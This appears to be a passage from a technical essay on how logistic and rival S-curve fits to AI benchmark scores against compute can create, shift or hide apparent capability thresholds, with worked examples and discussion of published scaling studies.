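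Sparse data can produce separation even when the true curve is smooth. Suppose six models are spaced tenfold apart in compute, and the true success rate rises from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase, with the curve's midpoint halfway between two neighboring models on a log scale. About 22% of such experiments would give an infinite slope with 20 attempts per model, and about 82% would with five. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) makes the general point that separation is not evidence that the true probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. By the same reasoning, an infinite fitted slope is not evidence of a jump.

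Software does not always report separation. An optimiser stops after some number of steps and prints whatever large slope it has reached. If the results on the two sides of the gap mirror each other, as in the example, it also prints a midpoint in the middle of the gap, because that midpoint gives the best fit at any finite slope. A reader could easily take this for a measured threshold. In *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026) show how confusing the output can be, using a survey of trips to a Texas lake in which everybody who had paid the annual user fee had also visited. The standard logistic fit in R, a statistics package, estimated the effect of the fee at 16 with a standard error of 603 and gave no warning. The p-value was 0.98, so an analyst might well have dropped a perfect predictor as irrelevant. With a different link between predictors and probability,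 the same data produced an ordinary-looking estimate and standard error, and the only signs of trouble were warnings during the fit. Rusch and colleagues recommend checking directly for separation in every such analysis.

One remedy is to add a penalty that grows as the curve becomes steeper. Kosmidis and Firth prove that a widely used penalty of this kind, which Firth introduced in 1993, always gives finite estimates in logistic regression and pulls the fitted probabilities towards 50%. With this penalty, the scores of 0, 0, 0, 20, 20 and 20 give a slope of about 7.4, a rise about 0.6 decades wide. With 200 attempts per model and the same perfect split, the slope would be about 12. The extra attempts add no information about where between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP the change happens, so these slopes mostly reflect the penalty and the number of attempts. Testing a model trained with compute inside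 that gap would be far more informative.

### From compute to loss, then from loss to accuracy

Small models often score at chance, which leaves no trend to fit on the lower part of the curve. Their loss on the correct answers may still fall as scale increases, so researchers have predicted loss from scale and then accuracy from loss. Meta used this approach for one benchmark when developing Llama 3. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

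They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of training text for each size. The whole ladder took 5.2×10^21 FLOP. The aim was to predict two much larger models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the ladder used less than 1% of their combined compute. For the first stage, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

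where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and L is the task loss, measured on the text of the correct answer. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. To reduce noise, they averaged each model's loss over its last five saved checkpoints.

For the second stage, they fitted accuracy as a logistic function of task loss, with a free floor, ceiling, slope and midpoint. They used checkpoints from throughout training, which gave about 1,400 points per benchmark instead of 16. They discarded the first 10% of each run, smoothed loss and accuracy with a moving average over five checkpoints, and fitted the curve by least squares. They also added an artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the fit from breaking down on noisy benchmarks. The fitted ceilings were 99% or 100% on all eight benchmarks, probably largely because of that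 point, since the small models' accuracy was far below 100%. Neighbouring checkpoints of the same run resemble one another, so the 1,400 points carry much less information than 1,400 independent ones would.

The two stages together predicted four benchmarks to within about two percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Error for the 7-billion model (points) | Error for the 13-billion model (points) |
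|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

On the two ARC science-question benchmarks, most of the error came from the first stage, which predicted too high a loss and so led the logistic curve to predict too low an accuracy. Benchmarks whose loss fluctuated more across the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model tended to have larger errors in the second stage. When Bhagia and colleagues merged the stages into a single formula with seven free parameters, they had only the 16 final checkpoints to fit it to. The average error rose above 30 points, and the fitted curve for CommonsenseQA did not depend on model size.

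A curve that is logistic in loss is not logistic in log compute, because loss falls quickly at first and then levels off towards E. The combined curve therefore leaves its floor more sharply than it approaches its top, and it may stop well short of the ceiling. For MMLU, the fitted E is 0.45, where the second-stage curve gives an accuracy of about 77%. According to the fit, no amount of scaling with the same training recipe would take accuracy past that, although the logistic curve itself has a ceiling of 100%.

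In all these results, the model's answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. When the model had to give the letter of the right option instead, accuracy stayed at chance early in training, rose rapidly and then improved slowly. The rapid rise came at the same point in training on every benchmark, around step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Given the batch sizes and parameter counts, both points correspond to about 1.2 to 1.3×10^22 FLOP. The agreement is close, but it rests on two models and rounded step counts.

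No logistic curve could describe the relation between loss and accuracy in this format. Bhagia and colleagues got a good fit only by leaving out the steep rise in accuracy and using later checkpoints of the large models themselves. That brought the error on MMLU below half a point, but it required about half of the smaller model's training and a quarter of the larger one's. The fit could forecast the slow improvement after the steep rise, but not the rise itself.

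Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, had the same shortage of information because most of their own small models scored no better than guessing. They added well-trained public models to fit the second stage. They then ran both stages backwards to estimate, from a model's score, how many parameters a reference model would need to match it.

### Sigmoids in current use

Researchers now often skip the intermediate loss and fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, directly to scores against the logarithm of a resource. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does this for pass rates during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits a similar curve to the share of problems solved, using the number of generated answers as a proxy for compute. It fixes the floor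 at the first observed solve rate and excludes data from before 100,000 generations, because the earliest points can disproportionately affect the fit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also takes its starting level from a measurement, the score before any reinforcement learning, and weights all later measurements equally.

These choices make the fits more stable, but they also affect what the curves can show about a threshold. The first measurement becomes the floor without an error bar, even if it is noisy, and a steep rise in the discarded early data does not influence the fitted slope.

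*EdgeBench* fits sigmoids to averages over many tasks, and the error of the fit shrank as the averages included more tasks. The evaluation group METR instead fits a logistic regression to individual pass-or-fail results, using how long each task takes people as the predictor rather than compute.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses perhaps the most widely followed sigmoids. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability with the formula score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))), where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The horizontal axis is capability rather than a measured resource, so the fit has to estimate each model's position on it along with the curves, using only the scores. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match,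 so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted all the parameters together by least squares, with a penalty on large values. They assumed that scores rise in a straight line with capability unless a benchmark is far too easy or too hard, and they chose the sigmoid as a smooth version of that ramp. The ramp itself, with sharp corners at 0% and 100%, did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests a fit on data left out of it. The mean squared error was 0.0095 for the ramp and 0.0098 for the sigmoid, a typical miss of about ten percentage points for both. The index's success is therefore little evidence that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve in particular. Ho and colleagues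 also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where nearly all the scores were still on the flat lower part of the curve.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaces the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions and returns a range of plausible values for each parameter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates slope with two equally difficult benchmarks. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

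The new version also treats noise much as a likelihood for pass-or-fail counts does. The standard deviation of a score is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score, so it shrinks as μ approaches 0% or 100%. However, the fit estimates a separate σ for each benchmark from the data instead of calculating it from the number of questions, which allows for overdispersion. A σ of 0.1 implies as much noise as a test of 25 independent questions, however many questions the benchmark has.

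Under this formula, a score near 95% leaves a model's capability about 2.3 times as uncertain as a score near 50% on the same benchmark. Scores near the ends are less noisy, but the curve is also flatter there. Epoch AI models scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so the method first changes a score of 100% to 99.9%. The fit depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100%, which is −6.9 at 99.9% but would be −9.2 at 99.99%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice affects the index. A likelihood based on counts would not need the adjustment, since a model with a true success rate of 97% can get 20 passes out of 20.

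## How a logistic fit can create, move or hide a threshold

Fitting software returns a midpoint and a slope for almost any scores that rise overall, even when a logistic curve describes them badly. The table shows three invented sets of scores. Each set covers six models spaced tenfold apart in compute, symmetrically around 10^24 FLOP, with the same number of attempts per model. The fits use maximum likelihood with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1.

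| Training compute (FLOP) | Two steps | Fit | Straight climb | Fit | One jump | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 10^22.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 10^23.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 10^24.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 10^25.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10^26.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

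In the two-step set, half the tasks go from certain failure to certain success at 10^22 FLOP and the other half at 10^26. In the straight climb, success rises by 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. In the last set, success jumps from 20% to 80% at 10^24. The fitted slopes are 0.67, 0.80 and 0.75, and the fitted curves are never more than four percentage points apart. All three midpoints are at 10^24, although only the last set changes abruptly there.

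### Thresholds where nothing happens

The curve fitted to the two steps is steepest at 10^24 FLOP, where it rises by 17 points per decade, but the true rate is flat there and for two decades on either side. The real thresholds, at 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, fall on gentler parts of the curve, so a reader who looks for a threshold where the curve is steepest would miss both. Half the tasks succeed at 10^24 FLOP, as the fitted midpoint implies, but the same is true anywhere between 10^22 and 10^26.

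The midpoint also depends on which models the tester includes. Leaving out the largest model moves it to 10^24.5, about three times as much compute. If the tester also lets the ceiling vary, the best fit becomes a step up to a 50% ceiling between the two smallest models, which shows the first threshold but rules out the second.

For the straight climb, the fitted curve has the correct crossing point, but it rises by 20 points per decade in the middle and only 8 at the largest model, when the true figure is 16 throughout. Every score is less than three points from the fit, and sampling error with 100 attempts per model is three to five points, so the mistake would not be detectable from the data. Real scores can be just as ambiguous. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to scores during reinforcement learning, and both agreed well with the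 data used for fitting. The paper warns that the sigmoid's midpoint is not a measured onset of saturation.

Two groups of tasks with different thresholds can also produce an average with only one steep stretch. Suppose the groups are equally large and each follows a logistic curve with slope b. The steepness of each curve is b·p(1 − p), which, plotted against log compute, curves upward only where p is below 21% or above 79%. For the average to be less steep at its centre than on either side, one group must be above 79% there while the other is below 21%. This requires midpoints more than 2.63/b decades of compute apart. With b = 2, two thresholds separated by less than a factor of 21 in compute produce a single S-shaped curve, and noise makes even wider separations hard to see.

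Ioannidou, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Heterogeneity assessment of functional T cell avidity*, which measured how immune cells respond to increasing doses of a protein fragment. They mixed equal numbers of cells from two clones, each descended from a single cell and with its own midpoint dose. The mixture's midpoint fell between those of the two clones, and its slope was shallower than either clone's. A double S appeared only when the two midpoints were far apart. Single clones had slopes from 0.37 to 1.86, about the same range as natural mixtures taken from patients, so a shallow slope did not prove that a sample was mixed.

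An average curve may not contain enough information to recover the individual curves behind it. *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally using threshold inhibition surfaces* (Kinnunen, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) simulated four populations of cancer cells exposed to a drug. One population had two separate groups of midpoints and another had a small resistant minority, yet the four average curves were practically identical. Plotting the share of cells inhibited past a set level at each dose made the populations easy to distinguish. A tester could do the same with a benchmark by plotting the share of tasks that each model passes at least half the time, although this requires repeated attempts at every task.

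Some AI researchers split the tasks into groups before fitting curves. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups tasks by how their difficulty changes across small models, fits a curve to each group and extrapolates only the groups whose curves look reliable. Wu and Lo found opposite trends on easy and hard questions, so they fitted the two kinds separately, using only models below the point where overall scores take off. The average of the two fits predicted the later rise better than a single sigmoid did on three datasets. But they located the take-off by eye, and chose a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy questions and a quadratic for the hard ones after seeing the shapes of the trends, which a real forecaster could not do.

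The logistic curve is a reasonable choice when a benchmark has many tasks whose difficulties cluster around one centre, because averaging over them still produces an S. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope in their index this way, as a measure of how widely a benchmark's tasks are spread in difficulty. Two well-separated clusters are a special case that a check of the fit can catch. With 20 attempts per model, the two-step scores would be 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20. The overdispersion measure used earlier, which should be near 1, would be 4.9. Independent attempts from the fitted curve would produce a value that large less than once in a thousand experiments.

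### Jumps and plateaus that disappear

In the table, success jumps by 60 percentage points between neighbouring models. The fitted curve rises by only 19 points over the same interval and takes 5.8 orders of magnitude of compute to climb from 10% to 90%. A tester who reported the fitted slope would describe a very gradual improvement.

The fixed floor and ceiling cause this. The three largest models all succeed 80% of the time, and a curve that must approach 100% can match that only by rising slowly. If the tester lets both limits vary, the best fit is a step from 20% to 80%, which matches every score exactly. The problem of separation returns, but the fitted curve does show the jump.

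Checking the fit is less dependable here than for the two steps. Scores of 4, 4, 4, 16, 16 and 16 out of 20 give an overdispersion measure of 2.3. Chance alone would produce at least that much scatter about 6% of the time, so the fit would narrowly pass a conventional test at the 5% level. The individual gaps between the scores and the fitted curve are more informative than their total, because the two largest, 21 percentage points each, lie on opposite sides of the jump. Formal tests of shape can use such patterns.

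A logistic fit hides plateaus in the same way. In the earlier example of six invented models, success hardly changed between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and then doubled at 10^25, but the fitted curve keeps rising across all four models. A reader who saw only the curve would conclude that success had improved steadily and would expect 57% at 10^24 FLOP, where the testers observed 40%.

That reader might still be right, because the 17-point gap is only 1.5 times the sampling error for 20 attempts, so the plateau may well be noise. Such noise is the best argument for a curve with few parameters. At 10^24, the standard error of the fitted rate is about 6 points, compared with 11 for the observed rate alone, because the fit also uses the results of the other five models. Getting the same precision from that one model would take nearly four times as many attempts. But the fit improves the estimate only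 if the logistic shape is roughly correct. If the plateau is genuine, the fitted rate is wrong despite its smaller standard error.

METR (2026) gives similar reasons for using a two-parameter logistic curve to relate success to the time a task takes people. There are too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, the method is easy to understand, and reproducing the analysis takes about 300,000 fits. But the top and bottom of the curve cannot move separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks may get a flatter curve. This can shorten the task length at which its predicted success rate is 80%, even though the model has not become worse at any task. With a large enough benchmark, METR would prefer a more flexible monotone curve for measuring high success rates.

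### Stray failures that move the curve

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, have known for decades that a few careless errors can distort a fitted curve. People sometimes blink, lose concentration or press the wrong button, even when the stimulus is obvious. The share of trials affected is called the lapse rate, and it lowers the curve's ceiling from 1 to 1 minus that rate.

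*The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) shows how much one lapse can change a fitted slope. An observer tried to detect a faint image in six blocks of 50 trials, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. With one trial left in the easiest block, the observer had made no mistakes in that block, and the fitted slope was 1.045. Wichmann and Hill then supposed that the observer blinked on the last trial and guessed wrong. This lowered the block's score from 100% to 98% and the slope to 0.560. When they let the curve's ceiling vary, the slope was 1.062, close to its value before the lapse. They used a Weibull curve, which is S-shaped but lacks the logistic curve's symmetry. Logistic fits are affected in the same way, because the cause is maximum likelihood's sensitivity to stray failures.

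A very large model on a compute axis is equivalent to an easy trial. Suppose six models at 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP score 0, 2, 10, 18, 20 and 20 out of 20. With a ceiling of 1, the fit has a slope of 2.4 and reaches 80% at 3.8×10^23 FLOP. If a wrong answer key then lowers the largest model's score to 19, the results are as follows.

| | Slope | Increase in compute from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Compute at 80% success (FLOP) |
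|---|---|---|---|
| No stray failure, ceiling fixed at 1 | 2.4 | 67-fold | 3.8×10^23 |
| One stray failure, ceiling fixed at 1 | 1.9 | 190-fold | 5.9×10^23 |
| One stray failure, ceiling free | 2.5 | 57-fold | 3.7×10^23 |

One failure in 120 attempts moves the 80% crossing point by more than half, even though the model that failed has over 200 times the compute of the crossing point. When the ceiling is a free parameter, the fit puts it at about 97.5%, which removes nearly all of the shift. METR has found the same effect in its task-length data, where failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and shift the 50% point.

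Wichmann and Hill ran 672,000 simulated experiments to see how serious the problem is in ordinary use. With the ceiling fixed at 1, lapses of up to 5% made the typical slope estimate as much as 30% too shallow. More trials narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing this bias, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95% interval. Fixing the ceiling slightly below 1 worked only if the assumed lapse rate was within about one percentage point of the true one. Wichmann and Hill therefore recommended estimating the lapse rate for each dataset, but limiting it to between 0 and 6%.

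Their remedy may be weaker than they thought. Nicolaas Prins repeated the work in a 2012 article, whose abstract the University of Mississippi reproduces. He confirmed that assuming a lapse rate of zero causes bias, but he still found significant bias in both the threshold and the slope when he let the rate vary as they had advised.

The right limits on the ceiling are also less obvious for AI tests. A careful human observer rarely lapses on more than 6% of trials, but a benchmark may have a larger share of flawed questions. The choice of limits matters most for crossing points at high success rates. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 reaches 99% at some amount of compute, so the fit gives a 99% threshold even if broken questions prevent every model from scoring above 98%.

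### A ceiling that the data cannot determine

Letting the ceiling vary works when some models are close to it. When every observed success rate is low, the ceiling and the midpoint become almost impossible to separate. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of A, the curve is

p(x) = A / (1 + exp(−b(x − m)))

Far below the midpoint, the exponential is much larger than 1, so p is close to A·exp(b(x − m)). Doubling A doubles this expression, and moving m up by ln 2/b halves it. The two changes cancel, so both pairs of values fit the data equally well. With b = 2, m moves up by 0.35 decades, or to about 2.2 times as much compute.

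| Training compute (FLOP) | Ceiling 50%, midpoint 10^24 | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 10^24.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10^22.5 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10^23 | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| 10^24 | 25% | 33% |
| 10^25 | 44% | 79% |
| 10^26 | 49% | 96% |

The two curves give success rates of 6.0% and 6.3% at 10^23 FLOP. A tester whose largest model was that size would need about 16,000 attempts on it for the difference to be twice the sampling error. One curve crosses 50% just above 10^24 FLOP and the other never does, so the data contain little information about whether the threshold exists at all.

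Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in curves that rise over time in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. They found that a long band of combinations of ceiling and midpoint fit early data almost equally well, and that this band shrank to a single point only as the data approached and passed the midpoint. They also found that fits to early data tend to place the midpoint close to the latest observation and the ceiling at about twice the current level. With AI scores, the same tendency would create a threshold just beyond the largest model tested and move it every time a larger model appeared.

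Part of the difficulty remains even with perfect measurements. Three error-free points determine a logistic curve that starts from zero, but only if the process is known to be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, so no amount of data from the lower half can distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. An analyst who fits a logistic curve to such data will still get a definite answer, but its certainty comes from the assumed formula rather than the data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) similarly conclude in *Predictability* that nobody can forecast an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives, even from error-free synthetic data.

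Adding more attempts at the wrong stimulus levels does not help either. The Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* simulates 3,000 trials on an observer who never lapses, spread over five stimulus levels from −1 to 1. The true midpoint is 0, but the best fit has a midpoint of −0.29 and a lapse rate of 6.6%. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 6.6% and 10% are nearly identical over the tested range and separate only beyond it. The Toolbox recommends spending some trials on stimuli so easy that any error must be a lapse.

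AI developers cannot always do this, because the equivalent is a much larger model that may not exist yet. They can instead look for other evidence about the ceiling, for example by checking the answer key or by estimating one ceiling from several model families tested on the same questions. Fixing the ceiling this way makes the midpoint much easier to estimate, but the ceiling needs to be well supported. In the example above, assuming a ceiling of 100% would create a 50% crossing point that the other curve doesn't have.

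*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a ceiling only for its smallest models, with 20 million parameters, because no other models' curves came close enough to levelling off during reinforcement learning. The fitted ceilings for the ten runs with these models ranged from 12% to 47%. Larger models would have needed about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run to get that close.

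Researchers can also test whether a fitted ceiling is stable by leaving out some of the data. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, removing the last 30% of the data lowered the ceiling by only 1.6%, and randomly dropping half the data gave it a standard deviation of 1.1%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* chose a sigmoid partly because its fits were more stable than those of a power law. Such stability is an advantage, but removing the last 30% is a weaker test than it sounds. If the measurements were evenly spaced in the number of generated answers, that 30% covers only about 0.15 decades of the logarithmic axis. Randomly dropping points barely shortens the range, so it tests sensitivity to noise, not whether the data extend far enough to determine the ceiling.

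## Rival curves and predictions beyond the data

The logistic curve is one of several S-shaped curves that analysts fit to success rates. The others often match it closely over the range of the data but give quite different forecasts for larger models. Every curve in the table has a ceiling of 100% and passes through a success rate of 10% at 10^23 FLOP and 50% at 10^24.

| Curve | Success rate at compute C | Steepest on a log axis at | At 10^22 FLOP | At 10^25 FLOP | Compute at 90% success (FLOP) |
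|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 1/(1 + (M/C)^k) | 50% | 1.2% | 90% | 1.0×10^25 |
| Log-probit | Φ(k·ln(C/M)) | 50% | 0.5% | 90% | 1.0×10^25 |
| Log-Gompertz | exp(−(M/C)^k) | 37% | 0.05% | 81% | 3.7×10^25 |
| Weibull | 1 − exp(−(C/M)^k) | 63% | 1.6% | 99% | 4.3×10^24 |
| Saturating power law | 1 − (M/C)^k | the low end | −62% | 72% | 5.5×10^26 |

M and k take different values in each row. Multiplying a formula by A lowers its ceiling to A. "Log-sigmoid" is another name for the logistic curve in log compute. Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

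The log-sigmoid and log-probit are symmetric about their midpoints. The log-Gompertz rises abruptly from its floor and approaches its ceiling slowly, and the Weibull is its mirror image. The saturating power law is not S-shaped, and it gives negative success rates at low compute, so analysts use it only above some minimum.

At 10^23.5 FLOP, midway between the two shared points, the four S-curves lie between 24% and 28%. A tester would need about 360 attempts at that compute for the gap between the highest and lowest curves to be twice the sampling error. Yet the four curves reach 90% at anywhere from 4.3×10^24 to 3.7×10^25 FLOP, and the power law reaches it about 15 times further out still.

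### Curves with more than one bend

None of these curves can describe a benchmark that improves in two separate stages. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · …

Here x is the resource, y is a performance measure such as the error rate, and the dots stand for further factors like the last one. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, y − a follows a chain of nearly straight segments, and each factor adds one "break" where the slope changes. The constant a is the limit that y approaches as x grows, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets the slope of the first segment. For each break, d is the position, c is the change in slope, and f sets the sharpness, with a smaller f making a sharper corner.

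The log-sigmoid is a special case of this formula with one break. Setting c₀ = 0, a = A, b = −A, d₁ = M, c₁ = k and f₁ = 1/k gives A/(1 + (M/x)^k). With more breaks, the curve can also fall and rise again, so unlike any monotone curve, it can fit double descent.

That flexibility requires a lot of data, because a curve with n breaks has 3 + 3n constants to fit. In the earlier two-step example, where half the tasks switch to success at 10^22 FLOP and half at 10^26, the error rate needs three breaks and therefore twelve constants, but the example has only six models. Caballero and colleagues point out that with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence for it, and they therefore judged it by its forecasts.

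On 72 image-classification tasks and 20 language tasks, with the amount of training data as the resource, the broken power law made the best forecasts in 69% and 75% of cases, respectively. The next best of four older formulas came first in 14% and 10%. Three of the four are simple power laws or close variants. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that these have no inflection point, although real curves often start flat and only gradually begin to improve. The fourth formula includes the log-sigmoid as a special case, which makes it a fairer comparison, but it came first on only 14% of the image tasks and none of the language tasks. These percentages count narrow and wide wins equally, and many of the curves were steady declines in error or loss with no sudden take-off.

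The test most relevant to thresholds was four-digit addition, where performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. Caballero and colleagues averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each data size, but they could forecast the curve only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break.

The sharper a break is, the less it shows in earlier data and the harder it is to foresee. Suppose a break has f = 0.1 and c = 2. At half the resource level where the break occurs, (x/d)^(1/f) is 0.5^10, or about 0.001, and the whole factor differs from 1 by 0.02%. Even a very sharp break is continuous, like a steep logistic curve. Caballero and colleagues call any curve with at least one break "emergent", including many that bend gently.

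### A ceiling forecast from half a training run

Reinforcement learning has provided a direct contest between the log-sigmoid and the saturating power law. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems every 100 training steps, with 16 answers per problem. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

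where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. They measured compute in GPU-hours, the work of one graphics processor for one hour.

Fitting A, B and C_mid all at once proved difficult, so the fit used a grid search. The search tried 71 ceilings (A) from 0.450 to 0.800 with 100 midpoints (C_mid) from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours, fitted B for every pair, and kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors. The fit left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, when the pass rate rose quickly and almost in a straight line. Three repeat runs suggested an error margin of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

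Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, and the log-sigmoid gave 0.645. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 and left the log-sigmoid's at 0.645. The pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The grid of ceilings tried for the log-sigmoid stopped at 0.8, so the fit could not have returned 1.0, but the best value was well inside the grid. The log-sigmoid result did not depend on leaving out the early data, since a fit to everything up to 50,000 hours also gave 0.645. A fit to the whole run gave 0.655.

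This forecast began after most of the curve's rise was over. The log-sigmoid goes from 10% to 90% of its gain over an 81^(1/B)-fold increase in compute. For this run, B was 1.70 and C_mid was 10,909, so that increase was about 13-fold, from roughly 3,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours. The fitted curve had covered 93% of its rise by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run tested a predicted gain of at most three percentage points. A second forecast, for a larger model, ran from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours and also began about 90% of the way up. Khatri and colleagues show that the log-sigmoid can locate a ceiling once most of the climb is over, but these forecasts don't test whether it can locate the climb from data collected beforehand.

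They also show that the two formulas agree at high compute. Write u for (C_mid/C)^B. The log-sigmoid has then covered 1/(1 + u) of its gain. When C is much larger than C_mid, u is small and 1/(1 + u) is close to 1 − u, which gives

R ≈ A − D/C^B, with D = (A − R₀)·C_mid^B

When u is small, the log-sigmoid and the log-Gompertz curve, exp(−u), are both close to 1 − u, the saturating power law. At u = 0.1 the log-sigmoid has covered 90.9% of the gain, the log-Gompertz 90.5% and the power law 90.0%. At u = 1 they have covered 50%, 37% and 0%. The three curves are almost the same near the ceiling but differ in the lower half of the rise, where most claims about thresholds are made.

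The power law's ceiling was far too high because the fit included data from that lower half, where the power law has the wrong shape. When fitted only to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, it recovered the right value. The two curves also differ less over the next doubling of compute than they do at their ceilings. A power law drawn through the fitted log-sigmoid at 5,000, 15,800 and 50,000 hours overstates the eventual gain by 40%, but at 100,000 hours it is too high by only 7% of that gain.

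### Four S-curves on the same data

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* compares all four S-curves. Five models each worked on 134 tasks in three 12-hour runs, and some went on for 28 or 72 hours on smaller sets of tasks. The typical error of each fit, on a 100-point scale, was as follows.

| Curve | Fitted constants | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 3 | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 3 | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 3 | 0.402 |
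| Weibull | 3 | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 2 | 0.717 |

The straight line is at a disadvantage because it has one fewer constant, but its error is nearly twice as large, and it predicts too high a score at 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours and 48.1 after six. A straight line in log time through those scores reaches 53.8 at 12 hours, but the model scored 51.3, so its progress was slowing even on a log scale.

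The ranking of the S-curves is much weaker evidence. The best and worst differ by only 0.014 points. Each score is the best the agent has achieved so far, so every curve is monotone by construction. Neighbouring points are also far from independent, because they share nearly all their history. The order could easily change with another set of tasks. ByteDance's researchers acknowledge that they cannot use the data to tell the two symmetric curves apart, and they choose the log-sigmoid on theoretical grounds.

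In their theory, the parts of a task that an agent has already solved help it solve the rest, so the rate of progress is proportional to y(1 − y), where y is the share solved. This produces a logistic curve for each task, but the benchmark average is also logistic only if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds. Otherwise, the average may still be a smooth S, but its fitted midpoint and slope will depend on the time window. Similar midpoints are a strong assumption because the individual curves include long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs.

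The researchers propose checking where the curve is steepest, which would be near 50% of the ceiling for the log-sigmoid, 37% for the log-Gompertz or 63% for the Weibull. This is a sensible test, but every model had already reached at least 69% of its 12-hour score after two hours, so most of the evidence about the steepest point must come from the first two hours.

A log-sigmoid fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining scores with a typical error below one point for all five models. Here too, the forecast began after most of the improvement, since the models had 88% to 94% of their final scores at six hours. For Opus 4.8, a forecast of no further improvement would have been off by only about two points.

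Averaging across tasks improves the fit because scores on single tasks rise much less smoothly. On one task, which involved reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, GPT-5.5's best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven steps, and only 27 of its 224 submissions raised the best score by 0.1 points or more.

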